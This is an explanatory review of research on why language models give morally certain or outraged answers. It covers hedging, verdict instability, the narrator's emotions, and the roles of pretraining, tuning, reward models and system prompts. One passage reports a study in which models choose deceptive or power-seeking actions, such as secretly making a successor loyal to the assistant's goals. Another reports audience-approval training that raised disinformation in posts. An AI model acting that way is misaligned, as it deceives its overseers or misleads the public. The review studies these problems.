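These figures look worse than they are, because the models had no information about which person they were predicting. If people flipped the coin at random a quarter of the time, a model that flipped equally often would miss three quarters of their flips. Fine-tuning clearly taught the models to be indecisive, but it is harder to tell how well they learned which choices people find difficult.

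Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, sent four models 690 simulated requests for moral judgements about minor everyday conflicts with partners, colleagues and others. No model refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict in about 65 per cent of its answers, but GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models more often discussed the situation without saying who was wrong.

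The format of the answer probably explains much of the difference. Ayad and Mitra allowed open-ended answers, while the kidney study asked the models to choose one option from a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) compared both formats using posts from r/AmItheAsshole. When the models received a post with no instructions, 21 per cent of their answers contained no verdict, compared with 0.2 per cent when the instructions asked for an explanation and then a verdict.

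Models also seem to have become more decisive when they must choose. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas with two possible actions, one of which breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They posed each dilemma 60 times, varying the question format and the order of the options. Nineteen of the models usually followed the rule, and newer releases from most developers did so more consistently than older ones. An earlier study found that models from 2023 were closer to an even split.

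### How much models hedge

In Ayad and Mitra's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave explicit verdicts most often, but it also relied heavily on words of uncertainty like "maybe" and "perhaps". All four models in the study used more than five such words in over half of their answers.

The verdicts themselves may still have been firm. The hedge count wasn't adjusted for length, and six hedges are much less noticeable in a 600-word answer than in a 60-word one. It also included hedged advice, such as "Perhaps a direct conversation would help", which an assistant could write straight after "You were wrong to cancel" without weakening that judgement.

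Hedges are useful if they appear where a model is likely to be mistaken. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* reports that hedges often do not match a model's internal confidence. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which tested hedging on factual questions, models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. A hedge therefore gave some warning of an error, but about three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

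Moral questions often have no agreed answer to check against, but researchers can compare a model's ratings with people's. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 144 short scenarios rated by 727 Americans. The confidence that three GPT models reported in their own ratings poorly predicted how far those ratings were from people's. The models were better at predicting how much people would disagree with one another, so they could, in principle, hedge more on the questions that divide people.

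### What changes the verdict

To measure how stable models' moral verdicts are, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and asked them to choose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there is too little information. They then changed either the story or the instructions. Some changes were trivial, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Others added a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". In others, another model rewrote the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang.

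| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs did not all agree) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Trivial edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Retelling | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
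| Same instructions in system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed verdicts about as often as asking again did. Retelling the story changed nearly a quarter of verdicts (27.3 per cent in the third person and 21.3 per cent in the first). Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered dilemmas and agreed that all kept the original conflict, so the retellings probably described the same dilemmas. But they could have changed how deliberate an action seemed, or how close to the reader.

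The last three rows are less representative because they come from 100 dilemmas that the researchers chose so that four verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party. Those verdicts were also the most stable, so changing the instructions would probably have less effect on a typical set of posts. The 55 per cent is particularly uncertain because a program had to infer a verdict from free-form advice. Two people who did the same for 100 answers agreed only 66 per cent of the time.

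Consistent answers to a repeated question can make a model's moral views seem more settled than they are. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 96 per cent of the dilemmas, but moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 39 per cent of its verdicts.

Repetition does give some warning, though. For a sample of 200 dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model 15 times and calculated

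uncertainty = −(sum of p × log p over the five verdicts) / log 5

where p is the share of answers that gave a verdict. The result is 0 if all 15 answers agree and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. With ten answers for one verdict and five for another, it is about 0.40. At that level, the researchers estimated that a change to the story would alter the verdict 35 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 15 to 25 per cent at 0.05.

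Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts. The three that showed their reasoning re-checked their conclusions most in the dilemmas where verdicts were least stable. Their reasoning therefore contained some sign of which cases were difficult, but a user who reads only an unqualified verdict would not see it.

### Why a firm but unstable verdict is unearned

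Someone who reads "You were wrong" will assume that the verdict depends only on the facts of the case. If the verdict changes while the facts stay the same, something else must have influenced it, but the reader can't tell that from such firm wording.

The changed verdicts give a rough minimum for the error rate. If each dilemma has one right verdict, and retelling the story doesn't change it, then at least one verdict must be wrong whenever the two versions get different ones. Since 24.3 per cent of verdicts changed, at least 12 per cent of all verdicts across both versions would be wrong. If some dilemmas have no single right verdict, a flat answer to them isn't justified.

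When a retelling made the case less clear, the models' explanations became slightly more confident rather than more hedged. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva scored confidence by counting words such as "clearly" and subtracting the count of words such as "perhaps". Third-person stories raised the score by 0.082 per 100 words, or about one word in 1,200. They call this shift substantial, but few readers would notice it. It matters more that the wording hardly changed when many of the verdicts did.

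Changing a verdict is reasonable when new details matter morally, and a model that ignored all such details would be a poor moral adviser. Sauter and Schirmer added such details to their dilemmas, for instance by making the hostages members of the decision-maker's family. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and people shifted by a similar 8 to 12 points.

A stable verdict can also be wrong, since a model may repeat the same mistake every time. Stability is necessary to justify a firm tone, but not sufficient.

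*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that an early version of ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Its advice was firm and its arguments were well phrased in both cases, and the advice influenced readers' own judgements.

### The narrator's feelings

Stories on social media often describe how the narrator felt, which may have little to do with whether the narrator was right. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether such feelings affect a model's judgement. They added an emotion to short descriptions of actions, as in "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy", and asked seven models to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable each action was.

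One set of 1,008 descriptions contained groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. The researchers counted a reversal when adding an emotion led a model to rate the unreasonable claims higher on average than the reasonable ones.

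| Groups reversed | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4% | 3% |

The 20 per cent figure therefore applies to one small model, and the most capable models reversed their judgements in only about one group in 25. Positive emotions generally led the models to judge actions more acceptable, and negative emotions less acceptable. Remorse was an exception, perhaps because a narrator who regrets an action seems to deserve some leniency.

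That exception suggests that the emotions were sometimes relevant. Some templates made the emotion a motive, as in "Out of anger" followed by the action, and people often care about motives. A model that changes its rating for this reason may be using evidence about the narrator.

Four people also rated 100 descriptions from another part of the study. On average, negative emotions raised their ratings by 0.25 points, but one person's average fell by 0.26 and another's rose by 0.85. With only four raters, it is hard to say how most people would respond, and these four did not take the reversal test.

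### Ratings more extreme than people's averages

A rating can also convey certainty, since calling an act "extremely immoral" leaves less room for doubt than calling it "somewhat immoral". Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study led by Matthew Grizzard, which compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings rose and fell with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good or neutral acts as better. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while people's ratings had 57 different values.

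Comparing one rater with an average makes both differences look larger. An average over hundreds of people can take almost any value, but a single rater tends to use round numbers. Averages also move towards the middle when people disagree. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, people rated the morality of handing an employee over to smugglers to save the other employees on a scale from 1 to 7. About 30 per cent chose 1 and 33 per cent chose 5 or more, so the average was about 3.4. ChatGPT always chose 2, which is harsher than the average but milder than the answers of those who chose 1.

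Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5's ratings were neither higher nor lower than people's overall. This is consistent with Grizzard's result, because harsher ratings for bad acts and kinder ones for good acts would cancel out. GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's averages but were typically off by about one point on a scale from −4 to +4. With such a high correlation, errors that large are hard to explain unless GPT-5 spread its ratings either more widely or less widely than people's averages. If it spread them more widely, Grizzard's finding would apply to a newer model too.

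Dillion and colleagues also asked models the same question 500 times and found that the spread of answers matched human disagreement poorly. The match usually improved when they asked a model directly how people's ratings would vary. A model that gives the same rating every time may therefore still contain information about how divided people are.

### Whether social media is the source

None of these studies compared models trained with and without social media posts. Saim and Jiang suggest that models may learn to link emotions with moral judgements from human writing, including social media, but they did not test this. Their results show that exposure to such writing can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B come from the same developer and probably learned from similar text, but negative emotions reversed nearly three times as many judgements in the smaller model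 as in the larger one.

Studies using Reddit posts give some evidence that models don't simply copy the certainty of the forum's commenters. Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole nearly always give a verdict. If models had copied this habit, they should also give verdicts without being told to. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that, without instructions, the models often gave none and blamed the narrator in only 9 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent when the instructions asked for a verdict first. Removing the forum's slang from the stories made the models' explanations slightly more confident, whereas we would expect them to become more tentative if the slang prompted models to imitate confident commenters.

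Forced choices better explain some of the apparent certainty, because a model that must pick one patient or one number can't express doubt. Forced choices can't explain why models ignored the coin, but a tendency to treat every question as a request for a definite answer might.

A tendency to sound certain could come from later training. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites Ulmer and colleagues' finding that models favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Models also leave out hedges when they answer factual questions, which suggests a general habit of answering firmly rather than one learned from moral arguments online. If the reward models used in preference tuning penalise hedges, they could produce this habit even in a model that had not trained on social media posts.

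## What instruction and preference tuning change

Instruction and preference tuning could make a model sound more certain, but could also reduce any ranting it learned in pretraining. Researchers can test what tuning adds and removes by comparing base models with tuned ones, or by giving the same tuning to models with different pretraining.

### Base and tuned models as social media users

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had four base models and five tuned ones reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Each model got a description of a user and wrote a one-sentence reply in that user's style. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from people's.

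At first the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model on every platform, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Base models were the hardest to detect. Adding examples of the user's own replies and related earlier posts to the prompt made all but one of the models harder to detect on every platform, and lowered accuracy for the base models to between 75 and 85 per cent. Size didn't help, as a Llama base model with 70 billion parameters was no more convincing than one with 8 billion.

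To learn what made the models' text detectable, the team trained a second classifier on features people can interpret, such as word length, hashtags, hedges, sentiment and a toxicity score. Toxicity was among the most useful features on all three platforms for nearly every model. A separate count of words by topic found differences in affection, optimism and positive emotion, and on Reddit also in aggression. With the better prompts, hashtags and emojis became less useful for detecting the models on X, while toxicity became more useful on X and Reddit. Because these measures are relative, toxicity may have gained importance only because other features became less useful.

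If tuning makes models calmer than people, we would expect base models to resemble people more closely than tuned models do, and toxicity to be one of the clues that distinguish tuned models' text from people's. The results roughly match this. The explanation would also fit the evidence that finished assistants write less angrily than people do online. In the experiment that added 4chan posts to a model's training text, preference tuning lowered toxicity when the researchers used it for that purpose.

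But Pagan and colleagues don't report whether the models were more or less toxic than people, and a classifier can use a toxicity score in either case. The base models' advantage is also in overall detectability. A tuned model could be easy to detect because it uses long words, yet still produce text as angry as people's. Two of the base models that were hardest to detect, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, were among the models whose topics and emotions differed most from people's. So a base model can be hard to detect without matching people's emotional tone.

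The comparison also mixes tuning with other differences. Only two of the base models, the smaller Llama and one from Mistral, had a tuned counterpart in the study. The rest came from different developers, who used different pretraining text. Researchers could settle much of this by comparing the toxicity of the replies that the two versions of Llama wrote to the same posts. To measure outrage, they would also need an outrage classifier.

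### How instruction tuning sets a model's opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through tuning to see when their opinions formed. They instruction-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, each on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a collection of requests and answers that a language model generated.

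At regular points in training, the team asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

The models' opinions changed early in training and moved towards those in the training examples. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. These shifts match the collections' content, since about 72 per cent of the WildChat examples about immigration were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Both collections'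 creators wanted models that follow instructions and had not set out to teach opinions about immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues then preference-tuned the models on two widely used collections of human and machine preferences. They compared three methods: reinforcement learning with a reward model, direct preference optimization (DPO), and SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO. The table gives the changes in percentage points for one of the collections, UltraFeedback.

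| Change after preference tuning | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning: support | +5 | +11 | +20 |
| Reinforcement learning: neutral | −5 | −10 | −18 |
| Direct preference optimization: support | +7 | +2 | +1 |
| Direct preference optimization: neutral | −13 | −12 | −10 |
| SimPO: support | +11 | +18 | +27 |
| SimPO: neutral | −10 | −17 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That is fair for abortion but less so for climate change, where SimPO shifted about a quarter of the answers. Neutral answers also became rarer in all nine comparisons, so preference tuning made the model take sides more often. Taking a side is only part of moralized certainty, because an answer can support a policy and still hedge heavily, but a model that takes sides more often has more opportunities to sound certain.

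The team thinks the changes were mostly small because the preferred and rejected answers in these collections usually take much the same position and differ mainly in length, tone and writing style. To test this, the researchers generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they labelled the supportive answers as preferred, direct preference optimization raised support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. Reinforcement learning left it unchanged, probably because that method penalises a model for moving far from its starting point.

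Preference tuning can change a model's opinions if the preferences are about opinions. Common preference datasets contain more information about style than about opinions, so they could change a model's moral tone a good deal while barely changing its positions. Bhatia and colleagues measured only positions, so an answer that calls a border policy "a disgrace" and one that calls it "probably too strict" would both count as opposition.

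The study also did not vary pretraining. Meta or Alibaba, which develops Qwen, pretrained all four models. The results show that instruction tuning can quickly override a base model's starting position on immigration, but not whether two models with different pretraining would end up with the same position.

### What survives from pretraining

Answering that requires pretraining several models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models of 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of text, to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly.

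The team trained one model on ordinary text and a second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more models were trained on the ordinary text with about 1 per cent generated documents mixed in, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries. One model's documents described AI systems that deceived people or grabbed power, and the other's described AI systems that had the chance to do so and declined.

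Each base model then answered questions in which an AI assistant could take a good or a bad course of action. In one question, the assistant designs its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's goals. The generated documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the questions. The team left the rest out of the documents to test whether the effect would extend to new situations.

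| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same instruction tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same direct preference optimization, on 270,000 pairs. Afterwards, with a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time. The model with the good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. The gap between them had been 36 points before tuning and was 25 points after it, so about 70 per cent of it remained. (The system prompt was not part of the first test, so this is only a rough comparison.)

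This is stronger evidence for persistence than the attempts to repair a model trained on popular tweets, because here the researchers controlled the pretraining from the start. But mainly the good behaviour persisted. After tuning, the model pretrained on documents about bad AI systems made fewer bad choices than the model with ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to train away, as in the 4chan experiment. Timing also seems to matter, since the tuned model did remain worse in some versions that added the documents about bad AI only late in pretraining.

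This may not apply to outrage, because the tests measure which action a model picks, not how it writes. The documents also closely matched the tests, and adding fiction about kind and loyal AI characters instead reduced bad choices much less. Angry posts about an animal shelter hardly ever describe how an AI assistant should answer a question, so they resemble the fiction more than the documents that worked.

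The tuning may also have failed to close the gap because, according to Tice and colleagues, its safety examples dealt mostly with toxicity and dangerous requests, while the tests were about deception and power. Ordinary safety tuning therefore addresses outrage more directly than it addresses the behaviour in these tests. It would probably reduce a habit of insulting people more than a habit of choosing power.

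### How pretraining can return through the reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

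Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom". More generally, when prompted for something good, the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher and the Llama-based models ranked words about personal achievement higher. Among moral words, the Gemma-based models ranked those about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, and the Llama-based models those about authority and fairness.

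Christian and colleagues found the same difference between relationships and achievement in the base models. When they trained their own reward models from both families on identical preferences, the difference persisted. So even if a developer carefully chooses whose preferences to collect, the reward model still partly reflects the text its base model was trained on.

This means social media text could also influence an assistant through its reward model. Even if tuning removes a habit from the assistant, a reward model with the same habit could bring it back. But the experiment covers only one-word answers about values, which show neither anger nor hedging, and Llama and Gemma differ in far more than the share of social media posts in their training data.

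### Moral judgement inside base and tuned models

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examines whether tuning changes the parts of a model that produce a moral verdict. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, focusing on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

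Their method uses pairs of phrases with opposite verdicts, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the same phrase with "Mocking". The model's verdict is the total probability of next words like "right" and "acceptable", minus that of words like "wrong" and "bad". To test one head, the researchers run the model on the "Mocking" version but copy in that head's output from the "Comforting" version. If the verdict becomes more favourable, the head helps to produce it. They repeat this for every head and calculate

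share of head *h* = |effect of *h*| / sum of |effects| over all heads

If a model had only three heads, with effects of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, their shares of the total effect would be 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If tuning halved all three effects, the shares would stay the same.

The smaller models showed a similar pattern. Across 73 moral pairs, the heads' shares of the effect in each base model correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 with those in its tuned version, so largely the same heads produced the effect before and after tuning. The total effect was 13 to 48 per cent lower after tuning in the four smallest models. Among the three larger models, it fell by 14 per cent in one and rose by 13 and 20 per cent in the others.

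Instruction tuning therefore seems to keep the mechanisms from pretraining and adjust how strongly they act. The reduction in the small models may mean only that they put less probability on verdict words of any kind, not that they judge more mildly. Liga and colleagues also gave the tuned models plain text to complete, without conversation formatting, so the models might behave differently as assistants.

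The attention heads that matter for moral verdicts matter just as much for verdicts on rudeness, carelessness and poor reasoning. A model could have learned to make such judgements from restaurant reviews and teachers' comments as well as from moral arguments. Because the test measures only whether a verdict is favourable, it cannot distinguish the furious post about the shelter dog from the calm verdict.

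### How a mild dislike of hedges can grow

For certainty, the most important part of tuning may be the reward model, whose scores *r* put the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Suppose that raters compare two answers about the shelter dog that differ by one word. One calls the decision "wrong" and the other calls it "probably wrong". If 60 of 100 raters choose the flat answer, the scores that fit their choices best satisfy

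r_flat − r_hedged = ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41

If raters choose the unhedged answer slightly more often than the hedged one across many pairs, the reward model learns to give hedged answers lower scores, even if no rater has a view about hedges. Some raters may find the unhedged answer clearer, and others may take it as a sign of knowledge.

The next step can magnify this preference. Christian and colleagues give the result that reinforcement learning approximates:

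new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β is a positive number that sets how strongly training follows the reward. A score difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the flat answer by 1.5 to the power β. The table shows how often a model that can only choose between these two answers would give the flat one.

| Strength of training | Model that started at 50% flat | Model that started at 20% flat |
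|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 60% | 27% |
| β = 5 | 88% | 65% |
| β = 10 | 98% | 94% |

At β = 1, the model that started at 50 per cent ends up giving the flat answer as often as the raters preferred it. With stronger training it gives the flat answer nearly every time, although four raters in ten preferred the hedge. In the last column, a model that started out hedging still hedges most of the time after weak training, but after strong training it answers almost the same way as the first model.

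The calculation does not inherently favour certainty. If 60 raters had chosen "probably wrong", the same training would have made the model hedge nearly every time.

### Whether reward models do penalise hedges

The available evidence suggests that they do, at least for statements of fact. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) reviews studies of how models express doubt. In one of these, reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones such as "I am sure that", and gave hedged statements negative scores. (Only the differences between scores are meaningful, not their signs.) The same study found that language models tend to use more emphatic phrases than hedges, and that this tendency is weaker in models without preference tuning. Another study in the review found a bias towards confident answers in both a reward model and a language model trained with direct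 preference optimization.

A reward model of this kind would score the calm verdict on the shelter, "was wrong", higher than both "was probably wrong" and "was, I am absolutely sure, wrong". *New York Times* readers showed a partly similar preference, since hedges reduced a comment's recommendations more than emphatic words increased them. If the people who rate answers share those readers' tastes, an assistant could learn to drop its hedges from their ratings alone.

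The examples used in instruction tuning may encourage certainty too. Ulmer and colleagues counted words and phrases that express confidence or doubt in four collections of these examples. Many were ambiguous, but among the clear cases, confident ones outnumbered doubtful ones in three of the four collections. The developers of Olmo 3 used one of the four, OpenHermes 2.5, as examples of good text when they filtered web pages for pretraining. OpenHermes could therefore favour confident wording in pretraining as well as in tuning, though nobody seems to have measured how much the filter changes hedging.

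The bias has persisted despite several attempts to fix it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and found that they all still had the well-known preferences for long answers, flattery and overconfidence. They propose correcting the simpler biases inside a finished reward model. *BiasReducer* (September 2026) takes a similar approach and lists confidence among the answer attributes it addresses. The reward models it works on turn each answer into a list of numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The method changes only the weights.

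*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models also often score long answers highly regardless of how helpful they are. For the hedged judgement on the shelter dog, a reward model might lower the score for "probably" and raise it for the extra sentence that gives the staff's side. An assistant trained on such scores could learn to lay out both sides at length and finish with an unqualified verdict.

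It is less clear that raters dislike hedges in moral answers. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia probably doesn't want to read "probably Canberra", but may find "probably wrong" sensible in a moral judgment about a dog that bit a child. Preferences may also depend on whether the rater agrees with the verdict. Researchers could easily test existing reward models by scoring pairs of moral answers that differ only in a hedge, with half the pairs reaching one verdict and half the opposite.

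### Certainty as the default inside a model

A small study of one tuned model offers a possible reason why hedges disappear so easily. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 450 short puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box, and the model is told which boxes are empty. It should answer that the pencil "is" in the third box if the other two are empty, and that it "might" be in either of the remaining boxes if only one is empty.

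The model always gave a definite answer when it should have, but it also gave one in 14 per cent of the cases where it should have expressed uncertainty. This rose to 27 per cent when the researchers invited it to answer "I don't know" instead, and to 80 per cent when they asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5.

The researchers then looked for features, patterns of activity inside the model, that pushed it towards "is" or "might", and found a small group specific to uncertainty. When they suppressed the top 20 of these on puzzles the model had answered correctly with a hedge, its hedging fell from 99 per cent to zero. When they strengthened the same features on 34 puzzles where it had been wrongly certain, it corrected 32 of its answers. Suppressing the features most specific to certainty changed nothing.

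Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default and that uncertainty depends on a few features that override it. If other models work the same way, tuning that weakens those features would make a model sound sure about everything, without teaching it anything new about confidence. But the study tested only one small model on logic puzzles and didn't include its base version. The default may come from pretraining, since most sentences in ordinary writing contain no hedge.

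### Training models to express doubt

Tuning can also restore hedges. Fine-tuning on people's choices had already made some models more willing to flip a coin between two patients. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to teach models when to express doubt about factual questions. In one version, the model gives an answer and then a confidence *p* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

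2p − p² if the answer is correct, and −p² if it is wrong

If a model reports confidence *p* in an answer that has a chance *q* of being correct, its average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time would average 0.36 by reporting a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 by overstating its confidence as 1 or understating it as 0.2.

Before this training, 88.6 per cent of the model's wrong answers were strongly overconfident, which Guo and colleagues define as a confidence above 0.7. Afterwards, 3.9 per cent were. The share of correct answers rose only from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent, so the model had mainly become better at judging its own answers.

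In the other version, the model can write a marker of uncertainty while it is still reasoning. A correct answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer loses 2 points without the marker and earns nothing with it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, using it gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below about 57 per cent. Training raised the share of wrong answers that came with a marker from 38 to 59 per cent. Accuracy also rose, from 18 to 29 per cent, but some of that gain may come from better formatting, because the untrained model had finished with a properly formatted answer only 59 per cent of the time.

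These methods show that training doesn't have to make a model overconfident. But they depend on a program that can check whether an answer is correct, and no program can do that for the shelter's decision. A developer could instead use human disagreement, rewarding a model for hedging on questions that divide people. GPT models can already predict this disagreement to some extent. However, people have agreed on moral judgements that were wrong, and a model trained this way would be most certain where people agree most.

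A model might also learn to report its confidence as a number without changing its prose. In the box puzzles, strengthening the uncertainty features changed the model's words much more than its confidence scores. Someone who wants fewer unqualified moral verdicts would have to reward the wording of the answer.

### Training on the approval of an audience

Most preference tuning rewards answers that suit one person with a question. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models to win over an audience, which is closer to how social media rewards people who post. They used a Qwen3 model and a Llama 3.1 model, each with about 8 billion parameters. In three separate tasks, the models wrote social media posts about news articles, campaign statements for real candidates for office, and sales pitches.

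For each article or candidate, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose the version they preferred. The model then trained on the winning version. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the results for disinformation, populist language and other problems.

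In the best-known result, a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation. Both figures come from the Qwen model trained with text feedback. The audience preferred its posts to the original model's 57.5 per cent of the time, and the engagement figure is the 7.5-point margin over an even split. Disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts.

| | Before training | Winning versions only | With text feedback |
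|---|---|---|---|
| **Social media posts with disinformation** | | | |
| Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| **Campaign statements with populist language** | | | |
| Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |

Training also made Llama's posts more popular with the audience, but disinformation in them fell, so the famous figure describes only one model and one method. Populist language increased less, but it did so for both models with both methods. The largest increase, from 26.7 to 30.0 per cent, is the 12.5 per cent relative increase that El and Zou report in their summary.

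Populist language is the closest thing to outrage that El and Zou measured. In the paper's example, the original model described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, the statement accused the "radical progressive left" of an assault on it. The new version contains two of the three parts of moral outrage, a moral violation and somebody to blame, and it is no less certain than the old one. They didn't measure anger or hedging, though, and populist statements can be cheerful.

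The simulated audience is the weakest part of the experiment. GPT-4o mini may have learned from its own training what voters are supposed to like, and real voters might react differently. El and Zou tested real people only on Llama's sales pitches, and participants preferred the trained model's version 56 per cent of the time. People choosing between two product descriptions also have less reason to signal their loyalties than people sharing a political post that their friends will see.

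Even so, the experiment shows how an assistant could acquire some of the habits of social media without training on more posts. The models wrote the statements themselves, with no angry examples to copy, and the training kept whatever the audience chose. Even with the same base model, a company that tuned its assistant on likes from a partisan audience might get more blame in its answers than one that used raters who value a fair account of both sides.

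## What system prompts can change

Training a model by rewarding it for an audience's approval changes the model itself and takes many rounds. A company can change how its assistant sounds much faster by rewriting the system prompt. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that a new prompt can quickly alter a model's behaviour without a full update.

### How a prompt selects a style

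A prompt only adds text to the input, so it selects among ways of writing the model already has. A model that has learned to write both newspaper columns and advice leaflets can answer in either style, and the prompt makes one more likely.

Suppose a man writes: "My brother borrowed my car and brought it back with an empty tank. I had to leave for work at five. Was he wrong?" Two companies run the same model with different system prompts.

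| System prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| "Write like a blunt newspaper columnist." | "Yes. He drained your tank and left you stranded before dawn. That's shameful, and he should pay for it." |
| "Use calm language and do not lecture." | "Yes, he was wrong. Someone who borrows a car should leave enough fuel for its owner to get to work." |

The verdict is the same, but only the columnist's answer expresses outrage. The answers are equally certain because neither prompt had an instruction to include doubts or the brother's side.

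A simplified model shows how large the effect could be. Treat every answer as written in one of two styles, columnist or adviser:

chance of outrage = *w* × (chance in columnist style) + (1 − *w*) × (chance in adviser style)

Here *w* is the chance that the model uses the columnist style. Suppose it expresses outrage in 90 per cent of its columnist answers and 1 per cent of its adviser answers. If *w* is 2 per cent without a prompt, about 3 per cent of answers contain outrage. If a prompt raises *w* to 95 per cent, about 86 per cent do. A real model has no fixed list of styles and can combine them in new ways, but the example shows why a furious answer under one prompt is weak evidence of how the model usually sounds.

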